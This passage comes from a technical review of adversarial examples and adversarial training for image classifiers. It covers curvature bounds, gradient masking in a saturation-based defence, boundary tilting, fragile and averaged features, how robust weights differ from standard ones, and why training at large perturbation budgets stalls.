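$$\|r\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

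With c = 0.5, the formula guarantees these distances:

| Largest curvature ν | Gradient length 1 | Gradient length 0.5 | Gradient near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Halving the gradient doubles the safe distance when the loss is almost linear, but barely increases it when the curvature is high. A network can have a gradient of zero at every image and still be easy to fool, because the loss may start rising a short distance away.

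Qin and colleagues give a simpler bound that needs no quadratic approximation. The loss changes by at most the change the gradient predicts plus γ. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the predicted rise is at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. This is the ε‖w‖₁ penalty for a linear classifier, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. The linear formula therefore describes robust networks better than it describes standard ones.

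A small γ means that the loss is nearly linear around an image. If the image is correctly classified, the loss must also be nearly flat there, because it can't fall below zero. Suppose the loss is 0.05 and a linear estimate from the gradient has some perturbation raising it by 1. The same estimate has the opposite perturbation lowering it to −0.95. The actual loss can't be negative, so the estimate is off by at least 0.95, and γ is at least that large.

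It's still possible that low curvature is just a side effect of becoming robust. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned standard networks without training on adversarial images. They added a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short step in the FGSM direction:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is the length of the step. Each entry below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

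| Network | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| Wide network | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |

Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was less effective than PGD. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain.

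Qin and colleagues got a similar result by penalising γ. With two attack steps per update and no other penalty, their network reached 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. When they also penalised the size of the gradient, their method beat their own version of adversarial training by about two to three points on CIFAR-10. So reducing nonlinearity near the data makes networks more robust, whereas the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear" suggests it would make them less robust.

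The damage an attack can do to a linear model depends on how steep the function is. A constant function is linear, yet no attack can change its output. Standard networks are better described as too steep near the data than as too linear, and curvature makes the problem worse in deep ones.

The original diagnosis by Goodfellow and colleagues was partly right. A network does need some nonlinearity to stay flat around each image and still tell the classes apart, but it needs that nonlinearity in the space between the images rather than close to them.

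### A defence that made networks less linear

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, based a defense on the linear explanation. They noted that the branches of biological neurons often behave like switches instead of adding up many small signals, and they trained networks to behave similarly. A penalty pushed each unit's input into a range where the unit saturates, meaning that its output barely changes. For a sigmoid unit, this is the flat part of the curve near 0 or 1, and for a ReLU unit, it is the region where the output is zero. They raised the penalty gradually during training and used no adversarial images.

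On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the results looked excellent. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
| With saturation | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

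In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own networks with the same penalty and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a standard network. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so it changes a pixel by the full amount even when the entry is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero. The attack therefore left 97.9% of the images unchanged, because every entry in their gradients was zero.

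They then made the sigmoid curves less steep, which barely changed the units' outputs but gave usable gradients. They computed the FGSM perturbation on this softened copy and applied it to the original saturated network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For the ReLU network, they instead scaled down the values entering the final softmax, and the attack reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

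Brendel and Bethge call the problem a numerical limitation, but it fits the usual definition of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines masking to include gradients that are too small to be useful, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists numerical instability as one way a defence hides its gradients.

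The reply doesn't completely settle the matter for the original networks, because Brendel and Bethge reproduced them without access to the source code. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that much longer attacks usually failed, including one of 30 million steps. But those attacks followed gradients computed through the same saturated units, so they could have failed for the same reason. The reproduction closely matched the original in accuracy and the shape of the weight distribution, so the original networks were much more likely fragile than robust.

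Nayebi and Ganguli also argued from the weights themselves. Their saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. In a linear classifier, the attack's effect is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for a given overall length, that sum is smaller when the weights are concentrated in a few entries. With 20,000 inputs, the sum for a weight vector of length 1 can be anywhere from 1 to about 141. This part of the argument is sound, but any protection the concentrated weights gave was too weak to stop FGSM once the gradients were usable.

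### Tilted decision boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation for other reasons. Their first objection is that adding pixels to an image increases both the effect of the perturbation and the score of the unperturbed image, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error, and the perturbations needed to fool them looked equally strong to a person, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

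This shows that more inputs do not automatically make a classifier more vulnerable. But enlarging a picture mostly copies existing information, so the new pixels support the right answer as much as the old ones did. If the evidence in an image partly cancels out across pixels, its total grows more slowly than the attack's effect as pixels are added, and the original argument applies again.

They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in their sense. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person could no longer tell the class either. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. This also follows from the ε‖w‖₁ formula when all the weight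 is on strong inputs.

In their own explanation, natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can cut the sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet on both sides of the cut. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a small step off the sheet. Random noise does little harm because it is unlikely to move an image in that direction.

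Tilting the decision boundary can bring images much closer to it with little effect on clean accuracy. Tanay and Griffin consider data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. If the variance in that direction were zero, the same tilt would reduce every image's distance to the boundary to about 16% of what it was.

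They distinguish tilt that a classifier needs for accuracy from tilt that does not improve accuracy. They attribute the second kind to overfitting and report that stronger regularisation removes it in linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt along directions in which the data barely vary. If so, adversarial perturbations computed against a robust network should stay closer to the sheet of natural images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that perturbations computed against their curvature-penalised network made images look like the wrong class. This fits the conjecture, although a deep network's boundary is much more complicated than a tilted plane.

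Boundary tilting is more compatible with the linear formula than Tanay and Griffin suggest. A tilted linear classifier puts weight on inputs, or combinations of inputs, that barely increase its margin on clean data but still strengthen the attack. The linear formula gives the damage caused by this excess weight, and tilting explains where the weight comes from.

### Fragile features and averaged features

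Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of what standard networks rely on is useful. Images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Standard training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, including ones people don't notice. The weak inputs in the earlier linear example are patterns of this kind.

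Their best-known experiment used only such patterns. They perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified well over half of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in natural images. This is strong evidence that fragile but predictive features exist, though it doesn't show that every adversarial perturbation works through them.

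The ResNet-18 above had 94.9% clean accuracy after standard training and 79.4% after adversarial training. If useless tilt were the whole problem, removing it should have barely reduced clean accuracy. The drop is easier to explain if robust networks have to give up patterns that were helping. It doesn't prove that they do, because adversarial training may also need more data to generalise.

Another explanation concerns the training algorithm. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks on high-dimensional data whose examples are nearly orthogonal. It proves that standard training leads to networks that small perturbations can fool, even though much more robust networks of the same kind exist for the same data. The vulnerability in this setting comes from which accurate solution gradient descent reaches, not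 from the data or the network's capacity.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way this can happen. Suppose each class contains several clusters, as "vehicle" might contain cars, ships and planes. A robust network could use a separate hidden unit for each cluster, but in the setting Li and colleagues analyse, gradient descent gives the units weights close to the average of all the clusters in a class.

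In a made-up example, two classes have ten clusters each, and all twenty cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre can tolerate a perturbation of length 0.71 at a centre. One that compares the input with the two class averages can tolerate only 0.22, because a perturbation in a single direction weakens the evidence for every cluster in the class. Li and colleagues also prove that training with the finer cluster labels makes the network learn separate features and become robust.

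The theorems cover small networks and idealised data, so they show that the bias can occur but not how much of a ResNet's vulnerability it causes.

### Which explanations predict a bad standard start?

None of these explanations was designed to predict what happens when adversarial training starts from standard weights, so the predictions below are inferences.

| Explanation | What standard weights contain | Expected effect on a standard start |
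|---|---|---|
| Too steep a linear response | Too much total weight | Harmless in a linear model, though possibly slow |
| Tilted boundaries | Weight on directions in which the data barely vary | Mild, since removing it costs little accuracy |
| Fragile features | Detectors for patterns that an attacker can reverse | Clean accuracy drops while robust features replace them |
| Averaged features | Units that mix several clusters | Possibly bad, since units have to separate |

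Under the fragile-feature account, standard weights can still be useful, because a standard network also learns robust patterns and can keep them. How useful they are should depend on how much of the network's accuracy came from robust rather than fragile patterns, and on whether the perturbation budget is large enough to ruin patterns that were safe at a smaller one. Averaging gives the clearest reason to expect standard weights to be a poor start, because if several units have nearly the same weights, they receive nearly the same updates and may take a long time to specialise. However, a random start may run into the same problem during adversarial training, so averaging doesn't necessarily make standard weights the worse choice.

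The curvature experiments count against any strong version of the claim that a standard start is bad, because a short run from standard weights made networks fairly robust at an ordinary budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with finished standard networks, and 20 epochs with their penalty raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 36.3% and 41.4%. Curvature fell and robust accuracy rose during training. They lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and increased the step length h gradually over the first five epochs. These choices resemble the low learning rates and gradual budget schedules that helped in other experiments.

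The averaging account could be tested with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are also grouped into 20 broader ones. One network would get standard training on the broad labels and another on the fine labels. Both would then get a new output layer for the broad labels and adversarial training at a large budget. If averaged features make standard-trained weights a bad starting point, the network that learned the fine labels should become robust more easily.

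## How do adversarially trained weights differ from standard ones?

Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training made their maxout network's weights more localised and interpretable. As evidence, they printed first-layer weights from a standard network and an adversarially trained one side by side. Each first-layer unit takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, and the network's design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so it is notable that adversarial training concentrated a unit's weights in one part of the image.

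Goodfellow and colleagues compared the weights by eye, using one dataset, one kind of network and adversarial training on FGSM examples. They showed that the two kinds of weights can look different, but they did not use either network as a starting point for further training. Shaeiri and colleagues' claim is stronger, because weights that look different may still be easy to reach from each other.

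### Thresholds in an MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues compared a standard MNIST network with two networks adversarially trained at 0.3, which differed from each other only in their random starting weights. All three had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture.

Both robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales the picture. Together with the constant that the layer adds and the ReLU that follows, it computes

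$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel value x. This is a threshold, because the output is zero until αx exceeds β. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, a pixel that starts below 0.2 gives zero whatever the attacker does to it. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, so most of the attacker's changes never get past the first layer.

A network with several thresholds could do even better. For example, ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6) is 0 for every pixel up to 0.4 and 0.2 for every pixel from 0.6 upwards. This is effectively the rounding trick from the simplified MNIST model, and it removes every perturbation of up to 0.4 from a pure black or white pixel. Mądry and colleagues did not check whether their networks combine the three thresholded copies in this way.

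Mądry and colleagues also found differences in later layers. In the two robust networks, the second layer's weights were relatively sparse (many were close to zero) but covered a much wider range than in the standard network. The output layer's weights were similar in all three networks. Its biases, the constants added to each digit's score, were far from uniform in the robust networks and followed nearly the same pattern in both. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

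The two robust networks share these features, so the features are unlikely to be the result of one particular random initialization. But they are not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

One reason a robust start might help on MNIST is that a network trained at a budget of 0.3 already has thresholds and may only need to adjust them for 0.4, whereas a standard network has to develop them first. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies tracked the thresholds while the budget changed.

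### Are robust weights sparser?

Adversarial training of a linear model has to keep the sum of the absolute weights small, which is a reason to expect sparse weights. This is similar to L1 regularisation, a penalty known to push many weights to zero, but the adversarial penalty can fade during training. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) therefore overstates the similarity when it describes the two as equivalent.

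The same work reports that adversarially trained deep networks often have many sparse layers, but it gives no figures. It is hard to tell how much of the sparsity in its own networks comes from adversarial training, because they also had an L1 penalty and a pruning step that set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. The work also gives some evidence about the activations of hidden units. In an MNIST network adversarially trained at 0.1, removing units that were active on fewer than 10% of the training images did little harm to clean or robust accuracy. But without the same test on a standard network, it is hard to tell whether adversarial training caused this.

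*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) made a much larger comparison and found the opposite for weights. Robust models generally had fewer sparse filters than standard ones, with exceptions in the first layers and, on CIFAR-10, in the deepest ones. A filter counted as sparse if none of its nine weights exceeded 1% of the largest weight in its layer. The comparison used 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, covering 13 network designs and about 616 million 3 × 3 filters, and a standard-trained model for each design.

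The two results can both be right. Recognizing a digit takes little more than knowing which pixels are dark, so a few thresholds may be enough and most first-layer filters can go unused. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify robustly, and Gavrikov and Keuper think that adversarial training there uses capacity that standard training doesn't. In support, they note that standard networks also have fewer sparse filters when the dataset is more complex. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that robust weights are generally sparse.

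### More varied filters

Gavrikov and Keuper also compared the shapes of the filters. They rescaled each filter so that its largest weight had size 1, then used principal component analysis to find nine basic 3 × 3 patterns that can be combined to build any filter. One pattern accounted for 67% of the variation between filters in the standard models. The robust models had more diverse filters, with the variation spread more evenly over the nine patterns.

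They then measured how far apart the two groups were with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The accuracies in the table are averages over the models. The robust accuracies are for a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between robust and standard filters | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
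| Clean accuracy, standard models | 92.2% | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Clean accuracy, robust models | 86.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Robust accuracy, robust models | 56.7% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| 3 × 3 filters per model | 9.1 million | 9.3 million | 2.0 million |

The difference nearly vanishes on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect this is because the ImageNet models are smaller and less robust. These models still classify about 31% of attacked images correctly with almost the same mix of filter shapes as standard models, so a fair amount of robustness doesn't require an unusual mix. An unusual mix isn't sufficient either, since the standard ImageNet models already had diverse filters without being robust.

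On the CIFAR datasets, the differences were largest in the first layer and the last fifth of the network. In the deepest layers, standard filters mostly looked like simple blurs, while robust ones had more structure. In the first layer, almost all the robust models had many filters with weight only at the centre, which take a weighted sum of the colour channels at a single pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters act as thresholds, as in the MNIST network. For one CIFAR-10 model, they showed that such filters remove the perturbation from parts of a picture of a cat, such as the cat itself or the background. Their study left out the first layers of the ImageNet models, which use larger filters.

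A weakness of this comparison is that the robust and standard models differ in more than adversarial training. Many robust models on the leaderboard used extra training data, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper trained their standard CIFAR models without any. The leaderboard models also come from many research groups, which used different losses, schedules and amounts of regularisation. These choices, rather than the attacks used in training, could explain some of the measured differences.

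### One function, many sets of weights

Comparing weights directly has a further problem, which is that very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

In a hidden layer with two units, suppose the first has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Listing the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the units changes the list to (−1, 1, −1, 1), which points in the opposite direction, yet the network gives the same output for every input. The filters in a layer of 64 can be reordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

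Rescaling also makes weights hard to compare, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Liu and colleagues mention that earlier researchers used such rescaling to challenge the idea that "sharp" minima, where the loss rises steeply around the trained weights, generalise worse than flat ones. Claims that robust weights are larger, smaller or further away than standard ones should be treated with caution for the same reason.

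Rescaling or reordering a network's units affects some of Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements more than others. Their comparison of filter shapes rescales every filter and ignores the order of the units, so these symmetries are very unlikely to explain the difference it found. Their sparsity count is more sensitive to scale. Multiplying one unit's filters by 100 and adjusting the next layer to compensate would make nearly all the other filters in the layer count as sparse, without changing the network's behavior.

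Weight decay makes it harder to attribute differences in sparsity to adversarial training, because it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. If a filter stops contributing to the output, weight decay gradually brings it close to zero. Two networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, or for different lengths of time, could differ in sparsity even if both were trained only on clean images.

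One way around the symmetries is to measure the function instead of the weights. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, calculate how far an image is from the nearest point at which some hidden unit switches on or off. For one unit the distance is

$$\frac{|v\cdot x+a|}{\|v\|_1}$$

when the budget limits the change per pixel. Here v·x + a is the unit's incoming value, written as a linear function of the image x. Rescaling the unit multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, and reordering the units doesn't change which distance is smallest. Croce and colleagues found that these distances are small in standard networks. With a penalty that enlarges them, together with the distance to the decision boundary, they obtained networks whose robustness they could prove for many test images. Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding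 that robust networks cross fewer linear pieces is also safe from these symmetries, because they counted pieces along a line between images.

Both kinds of training could also start from the same network. One copy would continue on clean images and another on attacked ones, with the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. A third copy, trained on the clean images in a different random order, would show how much the weights vary without the attack. Any difference well beyond that variation could be attributed to the attack.

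### Which layers have to change?

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, avoided comparing weights altogether. They replaced part of a trained network and checked whether the result was robust. They divided four networks (VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) into six blocks each and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the whole network, either on clean images or adversarially.
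2. Choose a cut-off point, and give the blocks on one side of it new random weights.
3. Retrain those blocks with the other kind of training, and keep the rest frozen.
4. Test the result with a 200-step PGD attack.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 300 epochs of training and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarially training only the early blocks of a standard network made it much more robust, but it did not become robust when only the late blocks were trained this way. Retraining the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images destroyed its robustness and hardly affected its clean accuracy.

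When the CIFAR-10 experiment was repeated layer by layer for ResNet-18, retraining the first layer gave the largest single gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. Results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, were similar, although later blocks mattered more. For ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the middle blocks were important too.

On CIFAR-10, Gavrikov and Keuper found some of the largest differences between standard and adversarially trained filters in the deepest layers, but Siddiqui and Breuel could make a network robust without changing those layers. The differences in the deep layers may therefore be a by-product of adversarial training that robustness doesn't require. Changes to the first layer are more likely to be necessary, since that layer stands out in both studies.

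Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that non-robust networks cannot quickly become robust through retraining, but their experiments don't test this because they gave every block random weights before retraining it. The failures came from freezing standard layers, whereas Jeddi and colleagues started with standard layers, let them change, and got robust networks in ten epochs. At 8/255, Siddiqui and Breuel's block experiments even suggest that a large part of a standard network can stay unchanged.

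### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a theory of what adversarial training does to individual hidden weights, based on a two-layer ReLU network and artificial data. Each input combines noise with a few patterns, typically about k, from a large dictionary of d patterns, written M₁ to M_d. Each pattern counts toward a positive or negative label, and the label is the sign of the weighted total.

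Their account runs as follows:

1. At the random start, some hidden units happen to match one pattern slightly better than the others. Standard training strengthens this match until the unit detects that pattern.
2. Each training step also adds a little of the direction that agrees best with the label on average. This direction is a signed sum of all the patterns.
3. A unit therefore ends up with one large component and a "dense mixture" of small ones:

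$$w_i\;\approx\;M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

4. A clean input contains few patterns, so it hardly triggers the mixture, and standard training has no reason to remove it.
5. An attacker can add a tiny amount of every pattern at once, which triggers the mixture strongly in all the units.
6. Adversarial training shows the network such inputs, so it removes the mixtures and keeps the large components.

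In the formula, w* holds the weight of each pattern in the label, and Θ(k/d) means a number roughly the size of k/d. If d is 10,000 and k is 27, then, ignoring constant factors, a clean input of length 1 activates the mixture by about 0.003, while a perturbation of length 1 along the mixture activates it by about 0.27, a hundred times as much. Yet the mixture accounts for only about 7% of the unit's squared length, and this share shrinks as d grows.

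Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in the setting they analyze, adversarial training succeeds when it starts from standard-trained weights. The network trains against the fast gradient method, a close relative of FGSM, and reaches almost perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation within the budget. This budget limits the perturbation's overall length, stays constant throughout adversarial training, and can be close to the largest at which any classifier could be robust on their data. Training can therefore switch suddenly from no perturbations to a large budget, and the weights barely have to move.

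They started from standard-trained weights for convenience, because this let them follow each unit through adversarial training. Matching the units of two separately trained networks would have required understanding all the symmetries. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid learning the mixtures in the first place.

In the theorem's main analysis, a fixed rule raises the units' thresholds during standard training, so the network already has suitable thresholds when adversarial training begins. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, adversarial training had to produce the thresholds itself. The theory may therefore leave out the hardest part of starting from standard weights in practice.

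Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the two starting points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against the kind of attack used in training.

| Budget | Random start | Standard start |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per pixel | 82.3% / 61.4% | 83.9% / 61.9% |
| 8/255 per pixel | 71.6% / 45.7% | 73.7% / 46.0% |
| 0.5 in overall length | 78.3% / 59.8% | 79.2% / 60.0% |
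| 1 in overall length | 64.3% / 42.3% | 65.5% / 42.2% |

Robust accuracy differs by no more than half a point between the two starts, and the standard start is one to two points better on clean images. A stronger attack would probably lower all the robust accuracies, but there is no obvious reason it would lower them more for one start than the other. The result agrees with Jeddi and colleagues' success at ordinary budgets, but does not cover the large budgets at which Shaeiri and colleagues reported failure.

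### Do real networks change this little?

To test the theory on deeper networks, Allen-Zhu and Li measured the angle between a unit's weights before and after adversarial training. They froze the early layers of a robust ResNet-34, randomly initialised the later layers, and trained those first on clean images and then adversarially. They report the angle as a similarity score, which is 1 for parallel weights and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most units, the standard and robust weights score above roughly 0.8, while the trained weights and the initial random ones score below roughly 0.2. By this measure, standard training brings the weights most of the way to robust features.

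The high similarity depends partly on when training stopped. Adversarial training ended as soon as the network's accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because with weight decay the units could otherwise keep moving and even swap places. The experiment therefore shows that small changes can be enough, but longer training might have produced larger ones. The early layers were also already robust, and those are the layers Siddiqui and Breuel found most important.

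After the clean training phase, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had 0% robust accuracy even though all their early layers were still robust. This conflicts with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that robust early layers preserve robustness when the late layers are retrained on clean images. Different attacks may explain the conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li limited the perturbation's overall length and added random noise to the images, and the noise may cause layers trained only on clean images to fail. Until someone runs both protocols with the same attack, it is safer to treat robust early layers as necessary than as sufficient.

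Purification also doesn't easily explain the drop in clean accuracy. Removing the mixtures should barely affect accuracy on clean data, but the ResNet-34 in the table fell from 93.9% after standard training to 73.7% after adversarial training at 8/255. In real networks, adversarial training probably also removes fragile features that help on clean images, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. The feature averaging that Li, Pan and colleagues described would make standard weights a worse starting point than dense mixtures would, because adversarial training would have to rebuild whole units rather than just trim them.

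Some evidence from images supports the claim that robust features are purer. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from first-layer features and needed fewer features per picture when the features came from a robust network. They also found that the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, looked cleaner after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. This extends Goodfellow and colleagues' remark about interpretable weights to a second dataset, though the comparison, like theirs, was mostly by eye.

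### Which differences hold beyond MNIST?

The table shows where these studies found each difference.

| Robust networks, compared with standard ones | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding filters in the first layer | Yes | Yes, in almost all models | Not measured |
| Sparse filters | More | Fewer in most layers | Inconclusive |
| Uneven output biases | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
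| More varied filter shapes | Not measured | Yes | Almost no difference |
| Robustness depends on early layers | Not measured | Yes | Yes, and on middle layers |

Thresholding in the first layer is the only specific weight pattern that clearly carries over from MNIST to CIFAR-10. The extreme sparsity of the MNIST networks does not, so it is a poor guide to robust weights in general. None of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet measurements comes from a study of large budgets, where adversarial training from standard weights is supposed to fail. At ordinary budgets the two kinds of weights differ, but adversarial training has still turned standard weights into robust ones.

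## Why does training at a large budget get stuck?

Starting from standard-trained weights works at ordinary budgets, so the failures at large budgets probably come from how the larger budget affects training. Liu and colleagues treat standard training as the special case of a zero budget and study how the loss landscape changes as the budget grows. In their analysis, a large budget favours constant classifiers, makes gradients change abruptly and leads to sharper minima. The tendency towards constant classifiers is the best explanation for runs that never begin to improve.

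### When zero weights are the best weights

Take a linear classifier with K classes. Each class k has a weight vector w_k and gets the score w_k·x. The loss on an image x with label y is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\big((w_j-w_y)\cdot x\big)\Big)$$

If all the weights are zero, every exponent is zero and the loss is log K, or about 2.30 for ten classes. The attacker cannot change this loss because the scores do not depend on the image. For other weights, Liu and colleagues pick the wrong class m whose weights differ most from those of the right class y, and perturb the image to raise m's score relative to y's by ε‖w_m − w_y‖₁. This increase grows with the budget ε, so for any given weights that distinguish the classes, a large enough budget raises the loss above log K.

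Their proof has a gap because the budget it requires depends on the weights. With three or more classes, that budget grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, so the proof doesn't give a single budget that works for all weights. The theorem is still true and has a shorter proof. Once the budget is at least as large as the largest pixel value, the attacker can set every pixel to zero. All the scores are then zero, and the loss is log K whatever the weights are. The worst-case loss is therefore at least log K, so no weights can do better than zero weights.

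The exact threshold is often lower. When the classes are equally common, zero weights become optimal as soon as the attacker can give every class the same average image, even if individual images still differ. This follows from setting the slope of the loss at zero weights to zero. In the simplified MNIST model described earlier, where each pixel is −1 or 1 and matches its class template 80% of the time, a pixel that separates the classes averages 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other. A budget of 0.6 brings both averages to zero. The best linear classifier is therefore constant at budgets of 0.6 and above, even though a nonlinear classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or 1 would withstand any budget below 1.

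Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to deep networks, but a randomly initialised network does start out close to a constant classifier. They measured the adversarial loss of CIFAR-10 networks at ten random initialisations. It averaged 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 with an attack size of 8/255. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or 2.303. For MNIST networks with an attack size of 0.4, the average was 2.343. Training from random weights therefore starts on a plateau, where the network's output barely depends on the image, and has to move off it.

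### Why the gradient can change abruptly

Gradient descent works best when a small change in the weights changes the gradient only a little. Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss has this property and prove a weaker one for the adversarial loss:

$$\|\nabla\rho(\theta_1)-\nabla\rho(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here L_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the image. Changing the weights while keeping the attacked image fixed changes the gradient by at most the first term. Then replacing that image with the one that is worst under the new weights changes the gradient by at most the second term, because both images lie within ε of the original and so are at most 2ε apart. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero but the second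 does not.

The worst image can switch suddenly because the attacker picks whichever perturbation gives the highest loss. Suppose that perturbing a 4 towards a 9 gives a loss of 2.00 and perturbing it towards a 1 gives 1.99. A tiny weight update can reverse the order. The loss barely changes, but its gradient now comes from a different image. ReLU units also make the gradient jump, which adds constants to the bound but doesn't remove the budget term.

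The one-weight example from the first section shows how such a jump can trap training. At the budget of 0.6 used there, the slope is positive on both sides of θ = 0, so gradient descent moves past it. Liu and colleagues also plot a budget of 1.2, which lets the attacker pick any input between −0.2 and 2.2. The slope is then 1.1 just above zero and −0.1 just below it, so the loss rises in both directions and gradient descent settles at θ = 0, which makes the classifier constant.

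Researchers looked for abrupt switches in real networks by moving a trained network's weights a short way in two opposite directions and comparing the adversarial perturbations for the two copies. The perturbations stayed nearly the same along a random direction, but they became much less similar along the direction in which the loss curves most, and the robust error there rose sharply.

By the same reasoning, the shape of the budget should matter. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels with attacks limited in the usual norms, and finds the roughest loss landscape for the few-pixel attacks. Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to attacks stronger than the one used in training, accompanied this roughness even when the training attack took 20 steps.

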